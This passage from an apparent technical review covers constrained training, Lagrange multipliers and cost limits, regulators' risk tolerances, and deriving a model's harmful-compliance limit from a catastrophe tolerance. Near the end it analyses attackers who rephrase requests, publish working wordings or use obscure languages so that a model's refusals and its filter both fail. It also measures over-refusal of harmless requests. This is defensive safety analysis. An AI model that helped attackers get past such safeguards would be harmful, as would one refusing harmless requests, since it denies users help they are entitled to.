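The left side is the added penalty for relaxing the limit slightly more, and the middle is the resulting reduction in the loss. This reduction equals the Lagrange multiplier λ, which measures how strongly the limit constrains the model. The formula assumes smooth curves and a point where some relaxation is worthwhile. Hounie and colleagues also state a version for curves with corners, and prove that a balance exists whenever P is convex, meaning that each further relaxation of the same size helps no more than the last.

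Suppose a chatbot has a nominal limit of 0, and relaxing it by u brings further improvement at a rate of 6 − u, which falls to zero at u = 6. Let the penalty for relaxing the limit be h(u) = (β/2)u², whose slope is βu. The two rates balance when βu = 6 − u, or u = 6/(1 + β). The limit therefore moves from 0 to 3 when β = 1, to 2 when β = 2, and to 1 when β = 5. *A Constrained Optimization Perspective of Unrolled Transformers* (2026) also uses this quadratic penalty, which makes the relaxation equal to λ/β.

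Researchers can run the algorithm without knowing P. It repeatedly updates the model, raises u if λ exceeds the current slope of the penalty for relaxing the limit or lowers u if λ is smaller, and updates λ by comparing the measured cost with the relaxed limit.

The final limit is therefore not fixed, and a person has to choose both the nominal limit and the penalty for relaxing it. As with a fixed penalty, nobody knows in advance how much violation a given β will allow. Hounie and colleagues show that if the relaxation penalty rises linearly, their method is equivalent to an ordinary fixed penalty whenever the cost is at or above the nominal limit.

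The method also relaxes a requirement more when it is harder to satisfy. That makes sense in the image classification experiments, where nobody knows how insensitive to rotation a classifier should be. It is more worrying for safety, because a limit on harm matters most when a model could gain a lot by exceeding it.

Ding, Huan and Ribeiro (2024), in *Resilient Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, extend the idea to systems that act in steps, and allow the limit to tighten as well as loosen. Their method is meant for cases where nobody can specify every limit beforehand, such as dividing a fixed budget among many users. A person still sets the total, and the shares are determined during training. For language models, *Every Sample Counts* (2026) applies a similar relaxation to limits on individual training examples. The user again chooses a weight β, and as β grows, the limits move back toward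 their original values.

*Everywhere Learning* (2026) relaxes limits by capping λ at a number γ. Training then gives up at most γ points of the main objective for a one-point cut in cost. If meeting the limit would require giving up more, the model may exceed it. A smaller γ permits larger violations, so whoever sets γ helps set the real limit. Engineers may cap λ just to keep training stable, and this result suggests that doing so can loosen a limit without changing its stated value.

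### Temporary budgets for exploration

Some methods loosen the limit for only part of training. A robot that has to avoid every hazard from the start may settle for a safe but poor route and never discover a better one. If the limit is looser early on, the robot can find the direct route and then learn to follow it safely.

*Adversarial Constrained Policy Optimization* (Ma, Ji and Gao, 2024) starts training with a looser budget than the desired one and alternates between two steps. The robot first earns as much reward as it can within the current budget, then cuts its cost as far as it can without losing that reward. The lower cost becomes the next budget. Suppose the desired budget is 25 and training starts at 50. If the robot earns a reward of 20 at a cost of 50, then finds a way to earn the same reward at a cost of 40, the next budget is 40.

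This process can settle on the wrong number, so a correction pulls the budget toward the desired value:

change in budget = k × (desired budget − current budget).

If the budget settles at 35 and k = 0.5, the correction lowers it to 30, and the two goals alternate again. Training ends only when the budget settles at the desired value. This final limit is therefore fixed, and a person has to choose it, along with the starting budget and k. Ma and colleagues criticize earlier methods for requiring an expert to plan the whole sequence of budgets in advance. Their method needs less planning, but it doesn't help anyone choose the desired budget.

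*Efficient Exploration Using Extra Safety Budget in Constrained Policy Optimization* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) adds an adjustment to the original limit. The adjustment loosens the limit when an update moves the robot away from unsafe situations and tightens it when an update moves the robot toward them. A factor that falls from nearly 1 toward 0 during training shrinks the adjustment, so the original limit applies at the end. The method adapts this factor automatically, but a person still chooses the original limit.

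Xu and colleagues argue that their method should end up satisfying the limit at least as well as CPO, the older algorithm it builds on. That is a modest claim, because Ray and colleagues found that CPO failed to fully meet the limit on nearly all the Safety Gym tasks.

Both methods allow extra violations during training to improve performance afterwards. This does no harm in a simulator, but a robot learning in a real warehouse could injure someone while its temporary budget was in force, so its developer would have to justify that budget as well as the final one.

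### Inferring the limit from people

Researchers can also infer the constraint from people's behavior. *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (2022) does this using demonstrations from experts who are assumed to be obeying an unknown constraint. The learned constraints closely resembled the true ones in its synthetic tests, but this isn't guaranteed, because different constraints can produce the same behavior. A driver who never exceeds 60 miles per hour might be obeying a limit of 60, or might have a limit of 70 and not want to go faster than 60. The inferred limit also depends on which drivers the researchers observe, since cautious drivers would suggest a stricter limit than hurried ones.

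Li and colleagues infer the constraint from rankings and safe/unsafe labels of whole runs, much as Safe RLHF does for a chatbot's answers. The effective limit is the point where the labels change from safe to unsafe. In their robot and driving experiments, a program, rather than a person, generated the rankings and labels from the true cost and a limit the researchers had already chosen. The experiments therefore test whether the method can recover a known limit, but don't show where the limit should come from.

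Even recovering a known limit is difficult. One collision often leads to several more, so a few runs have very high costs. A model trained to rank runs can get the order right and still underestimate the costs of those few, which makes its estimate of the average cost too low. On the goal-reaching task, where the true limit was 20, a robot trained with the cost-learning method from Safe RLHF ended with a true cost of about 27. Li and colleagues push the scores of unsafe runs further above zero to correct for this, and their robot ended at 18.5. A third method overestimated the danger, and its robot ended at 8.2 but earned much less reward.

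Li and colleagues used the human judgments collected for Safe RLHF in their language-model test, so the limit came from that project's annotators and researchers, not from the chatbot's users or anyone its answers might harm. Li and colleagues assume that human feedback contains no noise or inconsistency, although the Safe RLHF annotators often disagreed.

### The record that should accompany a limit

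A reader should expect anyone who reports a cost limit to give five pieces of information. For the original Safety Gym experiments, the record would look like this:

| Item | Safety Gym's first experiments |
|---|---|
| Limit | 25 |
| Units | Average number of unsafe steps per 1,000-step episode, without discounting |
| Reason | None given |
| Approved by | No approval reported; the researchers set it |
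| Alternatives tried | None reported |

Converting a limit to different units can change how strict it is. *Stochastic Decision Horizons* sets its per-step limit at 25 × (1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.99, for example, this gives 0.25 per step, ten times the 0.025 that Ray and colleagues' limit works out to. The two agree only if γ = 0.999.

The reason for a limit should explain why that amount of harm is acceptable in the intended use. "Earlier papers used it" explains why a benchmark result is comparable, and "the robot learned nothing with a limit of 0" explains why a researcher needed a looser one, but neither shows that the limit is safe. If the limit changed during training, the record should also include its starting and final values and the penalty or schedule that changed it. The approver's name matters most outside research, where the people exposed to the harm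 rarely choose the limit.

Reporting results at several limits lets readers see whether the researchers picked a limit because it made their results look good. *OmniPiano* (2026), a benchmark in which simulated robot hands play the piano, reports results at four limits on a cost tied to motor power: 4.32, 14.4, 43.2 and 144. The researchers trained two algorithms three times each at every limit, and in the training time allowed, both ended with average costs above the strictest limit. Readers could not have learned this from the results for 144 alone.

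## How much trained behavior changes with the limit

Tightening a cost limit can leave a trained model's behavior unchanged, make it safer but reduce its reward, or stop it from doing anything useful. A developer can find out which to expect by training at several limits. A single run also provides some evidence, because the Lagrange multiplier λ indicates how much reward is lost to the limit.

### λ as the price of strictness

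Write J\*(b) for the highest reward that any policy can earn while keeping its average cost at or below b. Loosening the limit never lowers J\*(b), since every policy that met the old limit also meets the new one. Where J\* is a smooth curve, its slope is the value of λ at the solution:

dJ\*/db = λ.

At the solution, the best reward achievable under the limit b is J\*(b) = J_R − λ(J_C − b). Raising b slightly adds λ times the increase directly. It also slightly shifts the best policy and the best λ, but those shifts have almost no effect because the expression is flat with respect to both at the solution. For small changes in the limit, λ is therefore the reward gained per unit of loosening or lost per unit of tightening.

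Suppose the highest reward a model can earn under limit b is J\*(b) = 10√b, so the slope λ is 5/√b. At b = 0.04, the best model earns a reward of 2 and λ is 25. At b = 0.01, it earns 1 and λ is 50. Cutting the limit to a quarter therefore halves the reward and doubles the rate at which further tightening reduces it. This rate is accurate only for small changes in the limit. At b = 0.01, using λ to estimate the effect of loosening the limit to 0.02 gives a gain of 0.5, but the true gain is 0.41.

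Suppose a model trained with no limit would earn 3 at a cost of 0.09. Raising the limit above 0.09 changes nothing, so the curve is flat beyond that point and λ drops from about 17 to 0. At 0.09 itself, the curve has no single slope because it has a corner there.

The formula also assumes that training has found the best policy and its matching λ. λ depends on the units of cost. If a developer multiplies every cost and the limit by 10, λ shrinks to a tenth, but the model behaves the same. Comparing λ between two projects with different cost models is therefore a poor way to tell which limit is stricter.

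A penalty weight equal to the slope of the loss with respect to the cost limit may not keep the cost within that limit, even if the slope is correct. In the earlier example with a loss of cos x and a cost of sin x, the slope at b = 0.5 is about 0.58 in magnitude, but training with that fixed weight would give a cost of 1, above the limit of 0.5.

In a real run, λ is only a rough guide. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which extends Safe RLHF to models that handle images as well as text, traces λ through training. The starting model exceeded the limit, so λ quickly rose to the maximum the researchers allowed and stayed there. It then oscillated while the cost hovered near the limit, and finally fell to zero. Neither the maximum nor the final zero is a reliable estimate of the slope. The researchers chose the maximum, and the zero might suggest that the limit didn't reduce reward.

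### Slack, binding and unworkable limits

A limit is slack if the model would meet it anyway. Tightening the limit until it binds usually reduces the model's reward. As the limit approaches the lowest cost that any policy can achieve, little useful behavior may remain. If the limit is set below that cost, no policy can meet it.

Li and colleagues, who normally gave harder robot tasks looser limits, also tried a uniform limit of 20. These are the results for a standard Lagrangian method trained on the true cost:

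| Task | Usual limit | Reward at usual limit | Reward at limit of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah (running) | 5 | 2,619 | 2,803 |
| Walker2d (walking) | 5 | 3,057 | 3,075 |
| Humanoid (walking) | 5 | 5,876 | 6,248 |
| Push | 35 | 4.77 | 1.81 |
| Button | 40 | 8.96 | 2.62 |

On Push and Button, the uniform limit was much stricter than the usual one, and the robots lost 62% and 71% of their reward, respectively. Li and colleagues describe the returns on these tasks as near zero for all four methods they tested, too low to tell the methods apart.

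Making the limit four times as loose as usual raised reward by at most 7% on the running and walking tasks. The robots did use the extra allowance, as their average cost rose from about 5 to about 20. On Walker2d, reward rose by 18 points, while the original results varied by about 140 points between runs. A developer could keep the limit at 5 on that task and lose almost no reward, but would have to test more than one limit to know this.

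*HASARD* has simulated agents play six tasks built on the video game Doom. One version allows no violations, and any violation ends the episode or wipes out much of the agent's progress. On five of the six tasks, the standard Lagrangian method earned rewards between 0.01 and 1.15 in this version, compared with 7.5 to 42 under ordinary limits. The comparison is inexact because the no-violation version made the consequences of a violation harsher as well as lowering the limit.

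These zero limits were achievable because the benchmark's designers made sure agents could always avoid costs. The agents failed because they became too cautious to explore. But on the sixth task, getting to the bottom of a cave, the agent learned a route with almost no falls and earned 194. An agent trained to ignore cost earned 38 because its first leap ended the episode.

*Beyond Hard Constraints* (Brahmanage and Kumar, 2026) includes a limit that is impossible to meet. An agent crosses a grid but does not always move as intended. The researchers calculate the best policy exactly and find that when the moves become too unreliable, no policy satisfies the limit. During training, an impossible limit can look much like the failure to explore, since reward is poor in both cases. A developer might fix poor exploration by tightening the limit gradually, but an impossible limit has to be loosened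 unless the task can be made safer.

### Sweeping a penalty weight

Some experiments vary a penalty weight and set no limit. *HASARD* includes one, which trained agents with four fixed weights on cost. The average costs on three of its tasks were:

| Penalty weight | Remedy Rush | Precipice Plunge | Collateral Damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50.5 | 408 | 41.3 |
| 0.5 | 23.1 | 399 | 33.2 |
| 1 | 6.0 | 2.3 | 24.6 |
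| 2 | 0.03 | 1.2 | 8.6 |

The same weight produced very different levels of safety across tasks. In Remedy Rush, where agents collect health items and avoid poison, raising the weight from 1 to 2 cut the cost from 6 to almost nothing, but the reward fell from 18.3 to zero. In Collateral Damage, where agents shoot at enemies near neutral bystanders, a weight of 2 still left a cost of 8.6.

In Precipice Plunge, the cave task, the cost is health lost in falls. Raising the weight on this cost from 0.1 to 0.5 barely changed it, but raising the weight to 1 cut the cost from 399 to 2.3. The agents seem to have switched from jumping to climbing down. None of the four weights produced a cost between those two values, but two methods that trained under a cost limit ended with costs of about 44 and 45.

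The seven fixed weights that Dai and colleagues compared with Safe RLHF are also a penalty sweep. They show a range of possible trade-offs, but a developer can't use them to predict what would happen if the limit moved from 0 to −3. The training rounds that used those two limits don't show this either, because the prompts and the cost model also changed between them.

### Sweeping the limit on a language model

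The HC-RLHF experiments tested five limits on Llama3.2-3B, but mainly checked whether the model met each one. Han (2026), in *Safety as a Budget*, measured how behavior changed with the limit in Qwen3-VL-2B, a small open model that reads text and images. The cost of an answer was the probability, according to a separate scoring model, that it gave real help with a harmful request, so the limit was a permitted rate of harmful help. A second limit capped refusals of harmless requests at 10%.

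Han trained the model at three harm limits and tested it on 1,037 adversarial prompts it had not seen. Another language model judged the answers. Over-refusal is the share of 100 harmless but risky-looking requests that the model refused.

| Harm limit | Final λ | Scored harm in training | Harmful answers in test | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 23% | 12.2% | 4% |
| 20% | 0 | 15% | 12.0% | 2% |
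| 10% | 1.42 | 12% | 7.6% | 3% |
| 5% | 3.78 | 9% | 6.5% | 3% |

The 20% limit made almost no difference. λ rose briefly at the start but was back at zero by step 53 of 80, and the model gave about as many harmful answers as one trained without a limit. The 10% limit was binding and cut harmful answers by more than a third. The 5% limit lowered the rate of harmful answers by only about one more percentage point, but λ was still climbing when training stopped, so that model had not finished adjusting. Han reports that the tightest limit settled in a longer run of 120 steps.

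The training and test rates differ partly because Han chose harmful training prompts that the original model answered harmfully only some of the time. Keeping to a 10% limit on those prompts doesn't guarantee a rate of 10% or less on other prompts.

The safer models did not refuse noticeably more harmless requests, but the test had only 100 requests, so the difference between 2% and 4% is two answers. Han gives no separate helpfulness score for each limit, but accuracy on a test of general image understanding stayed between 79% and 81.3% for all the trained models, compared with 79% for the original.

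The random seed, which sets details such as the order of the training data, affected the results as much as the limit did. In three runs with different seeds, the 10% limit reduced harmful answers from 12.2% to 7.6%, from 10.8% to 5.1%, and from 10.0% to 9.8%. The 20% and 5% limits were each tested with only one seed, so the small gap between the 10% and 5% results could be chance.

The measured rates also depended on the judge. A judge that could see the images found harmful answers in 19.7%, 15.0% and 13.7% of cases at the three limits. Its rates at the two stricter limits were roughly double the other judge's. Both judges ranked the limits in the same order, so the direction of the effect is more trustworthy than any one percentage.

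Han also tried fixed penalty weights based on λ in the 10% run, where it peaked at about 2 and settled at 1.42. A fixed weight of 2 gave 8.1% harmful answers, close to the result with the limit. A fixed weight of 1.42 gave 12.0%, about the same as with no limit, so the final λ did not reflect the penalty weight that had made the model safer.

### When the scorer is biased

The λ update compares the limit with the cost that the scorer reports. If the scorer's average is wrong by a fixed amount, training that settles at a binding limit aims for

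true rate = b − bias.

Han found that a second scorer put the refusal rate on harmless requests at 18% when it was really 2%. With this 16-point bias, a 10% limit in effect required a true refusal rate of −6%. The weight on refusals kept rising even though the model almost never refused a harmless request, and this pressure against refusing weakened the limit on harm. Averaged over three seeds, the test harm rate was 11.9%, compared with 13.1% with no limit. After Han corrected the scores using a few hundred labeled answers, the same 10% limits reduced the harm rate to 6.1%.

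A limit can also become useless when the scorer's probabilities are too low, even if the scorer ranks answers perfectly. Han cubed the first scorer's probabilities, so that 0.5 became 0.125, which lowered the scores but kept the answers in the same order. Training then registered no violation, λ fell to zero, and 12.2% of test answers were harmful, compared with 7.5% under the same 10% limit with the original probabilities.

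A developer who knows that a cost model understates harm could tighten the limit to compensate. Li and colleagues tried this on a robot task with a true limit of 20, using training limits of 18, 15 and 10. The true cost fell, but the trade-off with reward was worse than when they corrected the cost model. The approach also requires the developer to know the true limit, which is impossible if it exists only in people's labels.

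A detail of the training algorithm can prevent λ from affecting the model's behavior. Han used GRPO, which samples several answers to the same prompt and reinforces the ones that score above the group's average. Take two answers to a harmful request, with harm probabilities of 0.2 and 0.6. In Han's setup their scores are 0.8 and 0.4 when λ = 0, and 0.2 and −1.4 when λ = 3. The gap is four times as large, so the safer answer should be reinforced more strongly. But standard GRPO divides by the spread of scores within the group, which is also four times as large, so the reinforcement stays the same. In these runs λ climbed to between 3.2 and 4.7 without making the model safer. Han fixed this by changing how the algorithm scales the scores.

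### Why a limit may bind less on chatbots

When a robot moves faster to earn more reward, it tends to hit more things, which raises its cost. Helpfulness and harmlessness may conflict less. Li and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model, on helpfulness alone. Gemini 2.5 Flash compared its answers with the starting model's for harmlessness and still preferred the trained model 60.7% of the time. The trained model's average cost was −0.57, so it met a limit of 0 even though training hadn't set one.

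Li and colleagues attribute this to a positive correlation between helpfulness and harmlessness in language-model training. The same correlation could mean that a limit of 0 doesn't constrain a chatbot trained on similar data. However, the result is preliminary, comes from one small model, and depends on the test questions. When someone asks for instructions to commit a crime, the more complete answer is usually the more harmful one, so a test set with more such requests might show a sharper conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness.

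Some of the difference between single runs at different limits may come from how well training happened to go. The model trained with Safe RLHF scored 4.05 for helpfulness, while the one trained on helpfulness alone scored 2.78. Adding a limit cannot raise the best achievable reward, J\*, so the helpfulness-only run must have stopped well short of the best possible model.

### Setting the budget after training

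A developer normally has to retrain a policy to change its budget. Brahmanage and Kumar instead train one policy that can work with any budget. Using recorded data, they first estimate the lowest average future cost that can follow each action. They then train the policy with the remaining budget as an input, drawing budgets at random but never below that estimate for the recorded action. After training, whoever deploys the system enters a budget, and the program updates the remaining budget at every step.

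When outcomes are uncertain, subtracting each cost from the budget isn't enough. Suppose an agent has a budget of 8 and takes an action that costs nothing immediately. The action leads with equal probability to a state where the lowest future cost is 3 or one where it is 9. The average is 6, so the action seems affordable, but an agent that lands in the second state with 8 left can't stay within budget. Leaving out discounting, Brahmanage and Kumar use the rule

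new budget = lowest future cost from the new state + (old budget − lowest future cost of the action).

The spare 2 carries over, so the new budget is 5 in the good state and 11 in the bad one. These average 8, which keeps the expected cost within the original budget, but the agent can still exceed that budget in an unlucky episode.

The experiments covered 38 simulated tasks, with three cost limits and three random seeds for each. Average cost was 57%, 67% and 81% of the limit in the three groups of tasks. The policies therefore stayed within the limit on average but often left much of it unused, and some competing methods earned more reward. The main results combine the three limits, so they don't show how closely behavior followed changes in the limit.

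For language models, *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* applies the trade-off between reward and cost while the model generates text, and leaves the model's weights unchanged. A simplified version of the idea would generate several complete answers and pick the one with the highest helpfulness minus λ times harm:

| Answer | Helpfulness | Harm | Total at λ = 0 | Total at λ = 1 | Total at λ = 2 |
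|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed | 5 | 3 | 5 | 2 | −1 |
| Cautious | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Refusal | 1 | −2 | 1 | 3 | 5 |

The system chooses the detailed answer when λ is 0, the cautious one when λ is 1, and the refusal when λ is 2. Changing λ requires no retraining, but the system can only choose among the answers the model produces.

Deployers can already control a model's behavior more crudely through written instructions. When Han told the original Qwen model to decline harmful requests, its rate of harmful answers fell from 17.1% to 5.0% without further training, but its refusal rate on harmless test requests rose from 3% to 25%.

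Budget-conditioned policies and limits applied during generation both let the deployer, rather than the trainer, choose how strict the limit is. A hospital and a game studio could use the same model with different budgets. The trainer then has to test the whole range of budgets deployers can choose, because results at one budget don't show how the model behaves at another.

### A sensitivity test

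Suppose a developer defines cost as the probability that an answer is harmful and proposes a limit of 0.10. It should first train a model without a limit and measure the average cost. If that is 0.23, a limit of 0.30 should change nothing, so the developer can use it to check the setup. It can then try limits of 0.20, 0.10, and 0.05. It should also train a model only to minimize cost, which gives an estimate of the lowest achievable limit, and test a limit slightly above that.

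Everything else should stay the same, including the prompts, the cost model and the length of training. Each run needs to continue until cost and λ have settled. If λ is still rising at the end, the run is unfinished, and if λ is at its cap, the cap may be setting the level of safety.

Three seeds are too few if the effect varies as much as it did for Han. The 10% limit reduced harmful answers by 4.6, 5.7 and 0.2 points, an average of 3.5. A standard 95% interval from these three results runs from about −4 to 11, which includes zero. Han's published interval of 2.5 to 4.6 is much narrower because it accounts for variation between prompts, not between seeds. With the same spread, ten seeds would give an interval of about ±2 points. It would take about 30 seeds to confirm a difference as small as the 1.1 points between the 10% and 5% limits.

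Training a large model that many times may be too expensive, and smaller models are an imperfect substitute. Han found that an 8-billion-parameter model already met a limit that had constrained the 2-billion-parameter one. A developer can use a small model to find the range in which changing the limit changes behavior, but should repeat the runs closest to the proposed limit on the model it intends to release.

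For every run, the developer should measure:

- average cost according to the scorer used in training, and the scorer's bias against a sample of human labels
- the share of harmful answers to new prompts, according to an independent judge
- helpfulness on ordinary requests
- refusals of harmless requests, including ones that look risky
- the peak and final values of λ, and any cap on it

The test sets must be large enough to reveal a difference that matters. If a model refuses 3 of 100 harmless requests, its true refusal rate could plausibly be between 0.6% and 8.5%.

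The report should give the result for every seed at every limit, including runs that failed to learn, so readers can see the spread as well as the average. It should also state whether the proposed limit was slack, binding or out of reach. If the model behaves the same with and without the limit, the developer shouldn't cite the limit as evidence that the model is safe.

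## Deriving a limit from a tolerance for catastrophic harm

A sensitivity test can show that a limit changes a model's behavior, but the behavior that remains may still be too dangerous. To judge that, a developer has to decide how much real harm it will tolerate and derive a training limit from that tolerance. Nuclear and aviation regulators have set tolerances for decades, but deriving a training limit from one is a newer problem and depends on guesses about attackers that are hard to check.

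### Tolerances in nuclear power and aviation

The table below compares the aviation and UK nuclear limits mentioned earlier with limits for accidents that kill many people. The UK figures come from the Office for Nuclear Regulation's (ONR) *Safety Assessment Principles* (2014 edition, revised in 2020). Koessler and colleagues report the aviation and Dutch figures.

| Regulator | Harm | Tolerance |
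|---|---|---|
| US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | A failure that would stop a plane from flying on and landing safely | 1 in a billion per flight-hour |
| ONR | Death of an individual off site from accidents at a nuclear site | Unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 a year, broadly acceptable below 1 in a million |
| ONR | 100 or more deaths from accidents at a nuclear site | Unacceptable above 1 in 100,000 a year, broadly acceptable below 1 in 10 million |
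| Dutch nuclear regulator | 10 × N deaths | 1 in 100,000 a year, divided by N² |

Koessler and colleagues give the UK figures for individual deaths quoted earlier per plant-year, but ONR states them per year for all accidents at a site combined. A site may hold several facilities, and operators often divide the total into quotas. A facility that only just met ONR's limits for a single facility would expose a person off site to a risk of about 1 in 100,000 a year, a tenth of the risk allowed for the whole site.

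*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) converts the FAA's limit of one catastrophe per billion flight hours to one per 114,155 plane-years, which assumes a plane that flies continuously. A fleet that flew 50 million hours a year would reach a billion hours in 20 years.

Regulators have chosen these levels in several ways. The UK framework goes back to *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations*, by Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE). Koessler and colleagues cite it as an example of a regulator considering the risks people already accept in activities such as driving. ONR's limit on accidents with 100 or more deaths draws on a 1990 report on a proposed reactor, Hinkley Point C. US nuclear regulators compared nuclear power with coal, its main competitor. Koessler and colleagues give no reason for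 the FAA's figure.

Most regulators seem to have copied their limits from another industry or country, much as robotics researchers copied the cost limit of 25. Many now use 1 in a million a year as the acceptable risk of death for an individual. They agree far less about large accidents. The acceptable frequency of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion a year. The Dutch rule is deliberately stricter on large accidents, requiring that one with ten times as many deaths be a hundred times less likely. An AI company that promised to meet "nuclear standards" would therefore still have a wide range of limits to choose from.

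Systematic weighing of costs and benefits is rare. Maritime regulators did it by estimating how much benefit aviation provides for each death it risks, then applying the same ratio to shipping. They measured benefit by company revenue, which would work poorly for AI because revenue may not reflect what AI contributes to basic science.

Between the UK's upper and lower levels, an operator must keep reducing the risk until the cost of doing more would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. This duty, to make risk "as low as reasonably practicable", still applies in law below the lower level, although inspectors stop pressing for improvements there. An older plant above the upper level may keep running only if it has no practicable way to reduce the risk in the short term, and ONR then expects a plan to bring the risk down. Training under a cost limit does not require further reductions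 once the model meets the limit.

Established tolerances can also change. In July 2026, ONR opened a consultation on a draft new edition of its *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026). The draft keeps the accident figures in the table but relaxes several of the lower levels for radiation doses. For a person off site during normal operation, the level would rise from 0.02 to 0.1 millisieverts a year. At the conversion rate ONR used in the previous edition, this would raise the yearly risk of death from 1 in a million to 5 in a million. ONR (2026) says in its consultation document that it considered likely doses around nuclear sites and how accurately they can be measured. The government has told the UK Parliament that an independent panel will review how the nuclear sector interprets tolerable risk, and ONR intends to update its framework once it has the panel's findings.

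### Using a tolerance directly or indirectly

Koessler and colleagues suggest two ways for an AI company to use a risk tolerance. The direct way is to compare each model's estimated risk with the tolerance. Instead of ending the project, a company that exceeds the tolerance could be required to run more thorough tests or to notify its board or a regulator, either of which might have a veto.

A company can use the tolerance indirectly, to set capability thresholds. It maps the paths from a model's abilities to the harm and sets the threshold at the level of ability where the estimated risk exceeds the tolerance. US nuclear regulators do something similar when they use safety goals to decide what new equipment or procedures all plants need.

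The main argument for a tolerance is that it refers to the harm itself, while a capability threshold might restrict an ability that turns out to be harmless. A shared unit, such as expected deaths, also lets a company compare cyberattacks with biological weapons and divide its safety effort sensibly. Koessler and colleagues concede that risk estimates alone would allow this comparison, but a tolerance adds a commitment to act on the estimates. A tolerance also leaves the company free to find better safeguards, whereas a rule requiring a particular safeguard might soon be out of date.

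A tolerance set in advance makes it harder for a company to look at an estimate and then decide that the risk is acceptable. But it also gives the company a reason to produce a low estimate. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators could check the estimates, or that companies could ask different experts about different steps, so that no single group could easily steer the overall estimate. For a biological attack, one group might estimate how much a model helps with acquiring a pathogen and another how much it helps with releasing it.

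They think the strongest objection is that the risk is hard to estimate. There have been few incidents to learn from, the worst outcomes are rare, and some paths to harm are unknown. AI companies know what their models can do and how people use them, while governments have the intelligence on who might attack and which targets are vulnerable.

Another objection is that developers of a general-purpose technology can't foresee or be responsible for everything people do with it. Koessler and colleagues reply that regulators can specify which harms count, perhaps starting with single events that do large-scale damage. Choosing a level also requires contested judgments, such as how much weight to give future generations, but they reply that companies already make these judgments implicitly whenever they release a model.

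They conclude that a tolerance should inform decisions but not determine them until risk estimates become more reliable. For example, a company could keep a capability threshold that seems too loose according to its estimate if it had good reason to distrust that estimate. This is sensible given the quality of the evidence, but it lets a company ignore an inconvenient result.

### How a tolerance fixes the minimum safeguard

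Campos and colleagues propose a stricter link between a tolerance and what engineers measure. They measure danger with key risk indicators, such as a model's score on a hacking test, and protection with key control indicators, such as how many times a month users get around the safeguards. For a given tolerance, each level of danger requires a minimum level of protection.

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* gives a fictional example using Cybench, a set of hacking tasks. If a model scores 60% on these tasks, the developer must protect the model at a specified security level to keep the yearly chance of $500 million in economic damage below 1%.

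Any two of the tolerance, the danger and the protection determine the third. Developers have few safeguards against the most serious risks, so Campos and colleagues expect that protection will often be more or less fixed. The developer then has to limit the model's capabilities. If it can't achieve the required protection, they argue, it must pause development.

A risk model connects a test score to real harm by breaking a scenario into steps and giving each step a probability. Experts could help estimate these probabilities. A survey might ask them which hacking tasks an AI model would have to complete to raise a criminal group's chance of getting malware into a large US company by 10 percentage points. Passing those tasks would then correspond to an estimated 10-point increase in that chance.

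Campos and colleagues also describe the tolerance as a budget for the developer to divide among capabilities. A developer that wants to improve its model's coding might give cyberattacks a larger share and leave less for other dangers. How strict a limit should be therefore depends partly on how many scenarios it covers. US regulators once set a separate limit of 30 in a million for each of the three main dangers of a rocket launch. They later replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three, so the total stayed about the same.

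### A worked example

Neither Koessler and colleagues nor Campos and colleagues extend the calculation to a cost limit in training. Doing so takes little arithmetic, as an example with made-up numbers shows.

Suppose a developer will tolerate 0.0001 catastrophes a year from one kind of misuse, which is one every 10,000 years. It expects 100 capable groups a year to ask the model for help, with one request each. A group that gets help has a 1% chance of causing the catastrophe, and a group that doesn't has no chance. Let q be the share of requests that get through. Then

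catastrophes per year = attempts × q × chance of success = 100 × q × 0.01 = q.

To stay within the tolerance, q can be at most 0.0001, so at most 1 request in 10,000 may get through.

The developer also runs a filter, a separate program that checks each answer before the user sees it. Suppose the filter lets through 1% of harmful answers, and that its mistakes are independent of the model's. The model may then comply with

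0.0001 / 0.01 = 0.01,

or 1% of these requests. If training gives harmful help a cost of 1 and any other answer a cost of 0, the limit is b = 0.01.

This limit has to apply to dangerous requests alone, because an average over all prompts depends on how many of them are dangerous. If 1 in 1,000 training prompts were dangerous, a model that complied with all of the dangerous ones would average 0.001 and easily meet the limit.

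In this example, a more dangerous model needs proportionally stronger protection. Suppose a stronger model raises a group's chance of success from 1% to 10%. Only 1 request in 100,000 may now get through, so with the same filter the model may comply with only 0.1% of requests. A developer that can't train the model to that standard or improve the filter has to reduce the model's ability to help the group or accept ten times as much risk.

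If some groups could succeed without the model, and the developer's tolerance covers only the risk that the model adds, the developer would instead use the increase in those groups' chance of success. The 0.0001 covers only one kind of misuse. If it were split equally among four kinds, the limit for each would be a quarter as high.

### What breaks the calculation

Changing one assumption at a time can put the same safeguards far over the tolerance. These figures are invented too:

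| Assumption | Catastrophes a year | Multiple of tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 0.0001 | 1 |
| Each group makes 100 independent tries | 0.01 | 100 |
| The filter misses half of the harmful answers the model gives | 0.005 | 50 |
| 1,000 groups, each with a 5% chance of success if helped | 0.005 | 50 |

An attacker whose request fails can rephrase it and try again. If each try has a chance q of getting through, the chance that at least one of k tries succeeds is 1 − (1 − q)^k. With q = 0.0001 and 100 tries, that chance is about 1%. To bring it back down to 1 in 10,000, the developer would have to let through only 1 try in a million. With the same filter, the model could comply with only 0.01% of requests, a hundredth of the previous limit.

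Real tries aren't independent either. An attacker learns from each refusal, and once a wording works, it may work every time. If the attacker publishes that wording, every group could get help, and the expected number of catastrophes would rise to one a year, 10,000 times the tolerance. Banning users after a few suspicious requests would reduce the number of tries, if they couldn't open new accounts.

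The model and the filter can also fail on the same requests. Out of 10,000 dangerous requests, the model would comply with 100, and the filter would miss 100 if it had to judge a harmful answer to every one. If the errors are independent, only about one request should get past both. But a request in an obscure language or a homemade code might cause both to fail, particularly if the developer trained them on similar examples. If 50 requests get past both, 1 in 200 gets through, even though each safeguard still has a 1% error rate on its own.

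Nuclear regulators also worry about shared failures. In its draft, ONR asks for several barriers against an accident, independent of one another where possible. An AI developer could make shared failures less likely by building the filter from a different model and different data, but it would still have to test the two together to find out how often both fail.

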